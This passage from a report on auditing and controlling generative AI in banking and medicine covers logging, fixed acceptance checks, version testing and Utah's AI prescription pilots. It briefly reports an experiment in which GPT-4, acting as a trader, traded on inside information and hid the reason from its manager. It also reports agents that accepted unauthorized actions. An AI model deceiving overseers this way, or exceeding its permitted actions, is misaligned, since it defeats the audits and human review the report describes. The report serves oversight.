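The best opportunity in banking is the change in US guidance of April 17, 2026, when the new SR 26-2 excluded generative AI. Researchers could compare American banks with British ones, whose guidance continued to cover it. If Y is the share of banks that use a generative model to process alerts, the estimated effect is

effect = (Y_US,after − Y_US,before) − (Y_UK,after − Y_UK,before)

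Suppose the share rose from 20% to 35% in the United States and from 22% to 30% in Britain. The estimate would be 15 − 8 = 7 percentage points. Subtracting the British change removes the effect of anything that influenced both countries equally, such as the release of better models. The estimate is valid only if the two shares would have risen by the same amount without the change in US guidance. Researchers could partly check this by seeing whether the shares had moved together in earlier years.

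The number of banks that use generative AI doesn't show whether they chose strong or weak models, so the survey should also record which model each bank chose, who holds its weights, and how much less capable it was than the best model available at the time. Researchers could then see how large the gap usually was and whether it was larger for decisions that examiners review.

The timing makes this study difficult. The OCC published its framework for examiners on November 4, less than seven months after the exclusion. A bank that takes six months to approve a new model would barely have had time to respond to the exclusion before the framework came out. The exclusion could also have sped up some banks and slowed down others, in which case an average effect of zero would hide both.

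The study would also need many more banks than the existing surveys include. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 10 percentage points, if the shares were between 30% and 40%, researchers would need about 680 banks in each country both before and after the change. Following the same banks over time would reduce that number. None of the surveys described here was designed for such a comparison.

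Studying global banks would allow a closer comparison with fewer participants. A bank that processes similar alerts in New York and London has the same managers, suppliers and budget in both places. If it used a strong hosted model in one city and an older model in the other, researchers could ask for the internal documents that explain the difference. They would have to check whether data protection law, which also differs between the two countries, was the reason.

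Researchers could also run an experiment instead of waiting for rules to change. They could show several hundred bank risk officers the restaurant alert and ask them to choose between a hosted model that is right 97% of the time and a self-hosted one that is right 94% of the time and can rerun any old decision. They would randomly give each officer a rule requiring identical reruns, a rule requiring testing and complete records, or no specific guidance. Random assignment would let them attribute differences between the groups to the rules. People may choose differently when real money is at stake, but the experiment would at least show whether the wording of a rule can change the choice.

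Researchers could take another approach with medical devices, because the FDA authorizes products individually and publishes a list of those that use AI. They could match devices that have a predetermined change control plan with similar devices that don't, and count how often each manufacturer updated its model. Manufacturers that ask for a plan probably intend to update more often anyway, so the fairest comparison would be of the same device before and after it received a plan.

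The draft Annex 22 may eventually provide a more direct test, since the industry's objections suggest that some manufacturers want to use language models in critical work. If the final text keeps the exclusion, researchers could record which already planned projects manufacturers cancel, move to non-critical work or rebuild with a simpler model. If it drops the exclusion, they could count how many manufacturers adopt language models and how many stay with fixed classifiers anyway.

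## Keeping a stronger model and checking its work

A firm that rents a strong hosted model can meet most audit duties without being able to rerun old decisions. It can keep detailed records, have ordinary software check what the model proposes, test each new version against the old one, and limit what the model may do. It can also use the strong model to build a fixed system that runs without that model. Only this last design could satisfy the draft Annex 22 for critical work. The evidence for all these designs comes mostly from small tests and early pilots.

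### Recording decisions instead of rerunning them

*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on AI agents that trade in financial markets and examines whether a reviewer could reconstruct a single decision from records alone. The reviewer would need timestamped inputs, the agent's stated reasons, a link from each order to the intent behind it, the model version and settings, and any human approval or override. No study recorded all five, and the closest recorded three. The survey covers published research, so firms' own systems may keep better records.

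For the restaurant alert, a bank could keep the following:

| Record | Contents | What an examiner can check |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The alert, the nine deposits and the customer's file as it stood that day | Whether the model had the relevant facts |
| Retrieved documents | The passages of bank policy that the software supplied | Whether the policy was current |
| Model and settings | The model named in the response, the prompt and the reasoning effort | Which system made the decision |
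| Tool calls | The sanctions search and its result | Whether the compulsory checks took place |
| Output | "Close" and the stated reasons | Whether the evidence supports the reasons |
| People | Who approved or changed the decision, and when | Who was responsible |

With these records, the bank can show the examiner in month 18 what happened, even if the provider retired the model in month 14. That should be enough for the FFIEC's procedures, and similar records could meet the AI Act's logging duty in the EU.

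The records can't show what the model would have done with a different input, such as a dental practice with the same deposits as this restaurant. The bank can test this by changing the customer's business and running the case again, but only until the model is retired.

The bank can run some altered cases in advance. If it processes 10,000 alerts a month at 50 cents each, running five altered versions of every alert would raise the monthly bill from $5,000 to $30,000. Doing this for a random 2% of alerts would add only $500. But the bank has to guess which changes an examiner will ask about. For changes it didn't test, it can only compare the logged decisions on similar customers, which may reveal a pattern but can't show whether the change would have altered a particular decision.

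The model's stated reasons are the least reliable part of the record. Ren and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-4, playing a trader, received inside information. In most runs it traded illegally on that information, and it rarely told its manager the true reason, so an auditor who trusted its report would have been misled.

Records from outside the agent are stronger evidence than its own. In a hypothetical example from the survey, an agent buys shares because of a fake headline. Its own books show 3,000 shares, but the broker's statement shows 2,800, and the original news feed does not contain the headline. A bank can likewise use the sanctions system's log to find missing steps like those Khatchadourian deleted from his records.

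The agent must not be able to edit its own log. US broker-dealers that keep electronic records must either use storage that nobody can overwrite or keep an audit trail that lets them recreate altered or deleted records. These rules cover the firm's books and may not cover an agent's prompts or memory, but a bank could apply the same standard to those too.

### Letting the model propose and fixed code decide

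Records help after a decision, but a bank can also stop some bad decisions from taking effect by having ordinary software carry out the final step. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (Mandl, Mandl and Häusl, 2026) describes how to do this without making the model deterministic. The model may take different steps and write different text on each run, but its result counts only if it passes a check that people set beforehand.

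The designers first decide which properties of a result matter to the next step. If π(y) stands for those properties of a result y, two results are equivalent when

π(y) = π(y′)

The software accepts a result only if π(y) meets a fixed list of conditions. For the restaurant alert, π(y) could consist of the decision, the transactions cited and the checks performed. Two recommendations to close the alert based on the same evidence would be equivalent even if worded differently. The conditions could require that every cited deposit exists, that the amounts add up, and that the sanctions system has a record of the search.

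Mandl and colleagues illustrate the method with an AI agent that adds a check for invalid international bank account numbers (IBANs) to payment software. The new code must meet seven conditions, such as passing the existing tests, using only approved software libraries and leaving the acceptance tests unchanged. Two differently written solutions would both pass if they met all seven conditions, but a working solution that used an unapproved library would fail.

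This check covers only what people thought to specify. If the requirements don't mention account numbers in lowercase letters, one accepted solution might allow them and another reject them. The problem is more serious for the restaurant alert, because software can confirm the total of the deposits but can't easily confirm that they are the restaurant's ordinary takings.

Mandl and colleagues therefore recommend different controls depending on how easily someone can check a result and undo its effects. The table applies their advice to a bank.

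| Action | Easy to check? | Easy to undo? | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding up deposits for a summary | Yes | Yes | Automatic checks |
| Closing an alert | No | Yes, at least for a while | Review of a sample, or review afterward |
| Releasing a payment after a sanctions search | Yes | No | Strict automatic check before release |
| Ending a customer's account | No | No | Human approval, or no language model |

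Their paper includes no experiment, but Ren and colleagues describe a test of a similar design for trading agents. The agent could only submit a structured request, and fixed code checked its identity, authority and approvals before releasing the trade. An agent without these controls accepted all 36 unauthorized actions, and an agent with the rules in its prompt accepted 20. The version with fixed code accepted none and allowed all eight legitimate trades. Eight cases are too few to show how often the code would block legitimate trades in practice, and it did not judge whether a trade was wise.

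In *Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems*, Dhage (2026) tested whether fixed code makes agents more repeatable. Two small open-weight models calculated expected losses on 12 loans and sorted 10 contract clauses into categories. The code set the order of the steps, allowed one tool per step, checked the results and limited retries. A stricter version also rejected any plan that was not in a fixed format. Each result in the table is the share of 100 runs whose full record matched the most common one.

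| Task and model | No fixed code | Fixed steps and checks | Fixed plan format added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans, Qwen 2.5 7B | 91% | 93% | 98% |
| Contract, Qwen 2.5 7B | 79% | 68% | 100% |
| Loans, Gemma 3 27B | 42% | 55% | 100% |
| Contract, Gemma 3 27B | 56% | 38% | 100% |

In both contract tests, fixed steps alone made the records less alike from run to run, but the agents had not become less reliable. Their tool calls and final outputs were already almost identical in successful runs. The records differed mainly in how the agents worded their plans, such as "load_document" in one run and "Load Document" in another.

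With the fixed plan format, the software logged a standard version of each plan instead of the model's own words, so the comparison no longer picked up differences in wording. That is reasonable if wording doesn't matter, but the jump to 100% is not evidence that the agents made better or more consistent decisions. They had already completed at least 97% of the tasks correctly without the fixed format.

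The stricter code made Gemma 41% to 47% slower than with no fixed code, probably because Gemma often had to rewrite its plan. Qwen became 14% to 25% faster. Dhage forced the models to use a particular tool at each step, which Claude Opus 5.5 doesn't allow.

This design fits the OCC's framework for examiners, which accepts varying outputs and ties controls to potential harm. It would not satisfy the draft Annex 22 for critical work. However, EMA's 2026 workshop was about controls of this kind, and the final annex may treat them differently.

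### Having the strong model build something fixed

A bank can have a strong language model write a program that makes the decisions, instead of using the model for each one. People test the program and freeze it. The provider can then retire the model without affecting the program.

Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested this approach with Claude Opus 4.5 in *Compiled AI*. A person describes the task, and the model writes short functions that fit into templates people have already tested. Automatic checks look for security flaws and coding errors, run the program in isolation and compare its output with known correct answers. If the program fails, the model tries again.

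The finished programs completed 96% of 400 requests without calling a model. Each request involved choosing the right software function and filling in its inputs. Writing the code took 9,600 tokens, while calling the model would have taken about 550 tokens per request, so the programs used fewer tokens overall after about 17 requests. This count excludes the time people spend describing the task and preparing correct answers, which would probably cost a bank far more than the tokens.

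The approach worked less completely on 5,680 invoices with scanning errors and many different layouts, because the fixed code that ran the process still had to call the model to read each invoice. This version got 80.0% of the key fields right, the same as using the model directly. The process was more predictable, but the reading still depended on a model whose output could vary and whose provider could retire it.

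The work on the restaurant alert would split similarly. A strong model could write code that counts deposits just under $10,000 and compares them with those of similar restaurants. The bank would still need a person or a model to read the owner's explanation and judge whether it was believable.

For the part that code can handle, this design lets the bank answer more of an examiner's questions than records do. The bank can rerun the program years later, even with the customer changed to a dental practice. If the program consists only of plain rules, like the fixed cash-deposit rule, it is not a "model" under SR 26-2. In a medicines factory, Annex 11 would cover ordinary code even for critical work. A manufacturer could argue that having a language model write the code is different from using one in the application, although the draft Annex 22 does not address this directly.

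A strong model can also label examples for training a smaller one. Suppose it labels 20,000 past alerts "close" or "escalate", and the bank trains a simple classifier on them, then freezes it. At 50 cents an alert, the labels would cost $10,000. Investigators could check a random sample of 500 labels. If 15 were wrong, the error rate across all 20,000 would be about 3%, plus or minus 1.5 percentage points.

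The type of error matters as much as the rate, because the classifier may largely ignore scattered mistakes but would learn consistent ones, as it would if analysts had made them. The investigators should therefore check more of the labels on rare and serious cases. They should also test the finished classifier on alerts labeled by people, because testing it against the strong model's labels would count that model's mistakes as correct answers.

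### Testing a new version beside the old one

If the bank keeps using a hosted model for decisions, it will have to replace that model every year or two. It can prepare by keeping a set of past alerts, running the old and new versions on all of them, and setting the rule for accepting the new version before seeing the results.

Suppose the test set has n alerts. The new version corrects c of the old version's errors and makes b new ones. The change in accuracy is

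change = (c − b) / n

A small fall could be chance, and so could a small rise. The bank can allow for this by calculating a lower limit that the true change will exceed about 95% of the time:

lower limit = change − 1.645 × √[((b + c)/n − change²) / n]

The bank might accept a new version only if this lower limit is above −1 percentage point. The table shows three possible results with 4,000 alerts.

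| Errors corrected | New errors | Change in accuracy (points) | Lower limit (points) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | 100 | +1.0 | +0.4 | Accept |
| 120 | 120 | 0.0 | −0.6 | Accept |
| 110 | 130 | −0.5 | −1.1 | Reject |

The new version's chance of passing depends heavily on the size of the test set. If the two versions are equally accurate and disagree on 6% of alerts, the new one has an 83% chance of passing with 4,000 alerts but a 36% chance with 1,000. A bank with a small test set would have to either reject many good models or tolerate a larger fall in accuracy.

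The average could also hold steady while the model catches fewer suspicious alerts, so these need their own limit. Suppose 400 of the 4,000 alerts are suspicious. The new version catches 14 that the old one missed and misses 10 that the old one caught, a gain of 1 point. The lower confidence limit is −1.0 point, which would pass if the bank tolerated a fall of up to 3 points. If the bank tolerated a fall of only 1 point, it would need about 3,700 suspicious alerts to have a good chance of passing an equally accurate model, and a small bank may not have that many.

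Running both versions on all 4,000 alerts would cost only $4,000, at 50 cents per alert for each version. Investigators need to review only the alerts on which the versions disagree. There are only two possible decisions, so when the versions agree, they are both right or both wrong, which doesn't affect the comparison. In each example in the table, they disagree on 240 alerts, which would take 120 hours to review at half an hour each. Investigators should not know which version made which decision. Reviewing only the disagreements does not reveal errors that both versions make.

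The bank should also run the old version twice. If the two runs differ on 80 alerts, some of the 240 differences between the old and new versions are ordinary variation and not the result of the upgrade.

Anthropic has recently given about 60 days' notice before retiring a model, so the bank needs to have the test set and the rule ready before the announcement. It should save the old version's decisions on the test set in case it needs them after the model is retired.

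Documenting such tests in advance could also help a lender avoid a new assessment under the AI Act. A manufacturer could include them in an FDA change control plan, though such a plan is hard to write for a hosted model. The tests don't satisfy a rule that requires identical outputs, because even a better version will decide some cases differently.

### Narrowing the actions: Utah's acne pilot

A regulator can also leave the choice of model open and restrict what the system may do. In October 2026 Utah allowed an AI from Nolla Health to issue initial prescriptions for acne. It can choose only from a short list of treatments and starts under close physician review (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). All the treatments are applied to the skin (Sunil, 2026, *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*).

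Patients fill in a questionnaire and scan their face from five angles. The review then loosens in stages, which ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes from the company's announcement:

| Patients | Physician review | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it | 4 weeks |
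| Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterward, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
| Later patients | A physician reviews 10% of prescriptions each month, and every case with a side effect or an escalation | Not given |

To move to the next stage, the company must get written approval from the state and meet safety targets, including 95% agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events. These two targets measure agreement and harm, so a system could meet them even if its explanations varied from run to run.

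The agreement target is fairly demanding for a small sample. If physicians would agree with the AI 90% of the time in the long run, the AI would have only a 6% chance of reaching 95% on 100 patients, or an 18% chance if they would agree 92% of the time. But physicians who review a finished prescription may accept a reasonable choice they would not have made themselves, so the measured agreement could be higher than if they had prescribed independently.

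Meeting the target of no serious adverse events is weaker evidence. If none occurred among 500 patients, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6%. The restriction to topical acne treatments is therefore important to the safety case, because it reduces the harm a bad decision can do before anyone notices.

The monthly sample would also miss many mistakes. Suppose the AI issued 1,000 prescriptions in a month and 10 were wrong. A 10% sample would miss all 10 about 35% of the time.

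The state's contract lasts 12 months and covers only the activities in the company's proposal, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026). Any change to the proposal needs written approval signed by all parties. The company cannot use its terms of service to escape liability for harm caused by the AI's output. The contract relaxes some state requirements but leaves federal law in force, so it would not replace FDA clearance if the product needed it.

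An earlier Utah pilot, in which the company Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions, gives some idea of how such a system performs. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. That agreement rate is below the 95% that Nolla must reach, but the two pilots involve different medicines and decisions. The sample was also small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians.

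After about three months, Utah had received no reports of serious safety incidents. Doctronic rated the disagreements between its AI and the clinicians as posing minor-to-moderate risk at most. However, the state did not yet have robust evidence of benefits, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*.

The Utah Medical Board objected to the Doctronic pilot in *doctronic letter from medical board* (2026), arguing that every refill needs a clinical reassessment because a patient's dose, side effects or other medicines may have changed. The Utah Department of Commerce replied in *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) that a physician was still approving every renewal. That answers the objection for now, but the pilot can't save physicians much work until the state relaxes the review.

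A bank could introduce a model for alerts in the same way. It might let the model close only alerts that involve small sums and established customers with no earlier reports. Staff would approve the first 100 closures in advance, review the next 400 afterward, and then check a sample of the rest. The restaurant's nine deposits just under $10,000 would fall outside those limits and go to an analyst, who could still use the model's summary of the file.

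### What the checks cost

The engineering work can be large, because people have to write the conditions, build the logs, maintain the test set and put all of it under change control. Mandl and colleagues expect engineers to spend less time producing work and more time specifying what is acceptable, but they have not measured how much effort this takes.

A bank that runs its own frozen model still needs records and checks, because the model can repeat the same wrong decision. The extra cost of renting a model comes mainly from testing new versions on the provider's schedule.

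Proper human review takes a lot of staff time. Suppose a model handles 10,000 alerts a month and gets 97% of them right. A reviewer would go through about 32 correct decisions for every wrong one. Reviewing every decision would take 5,000 hours a month at half an hour each, or about 830 hours at five minutes each, but five minutes would leave reviewers little time to look beyond the model's own explanation.

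Reviewers who rarely find a mistake may also stop looking carefully, as happened with the risk ratings in Bhandari's case. Ren and colleagues suggest having them check the original records instead of the AI's summary. A bank can measure how well the review works by secretly adding files with known errors. If reviewers caught 35 of 50, their true detection rate would probably be between 57% and 83%, so the bank could not rely on them to find every error.

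A second model could review the work, but its checks might vary or repeat their own mistakes, as the gates in *DFAH-Bench* did. Ren and colleagues propose that an AI reviewer should be unable to change records, come from a different model family than the agent it reviews, and cite a record for every finding, with a person still signing off.

With a hosted model, the bank's logs may be incomplete because it can record what it sent and received, but not a fault on the provider's servers or a change in how the provider routes requests. Even good logs don't make the cause of a failure obvious. Ren and colleagues cite a 2025 benchmark of failures in teams of AI agents, in which the best method identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases but the decisive step in only 14.2%.

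A bank should find gaps in its logs before an examiner does. Each month, it could pick 20 alerts at random and ask someone who had no part in the decisions to reconstruct them from the records alone. Even if all 20 attempts succeeded, the true success rate could be as low as 86%, so the bank would need to repeat the exercise for several months before relying on its logs.
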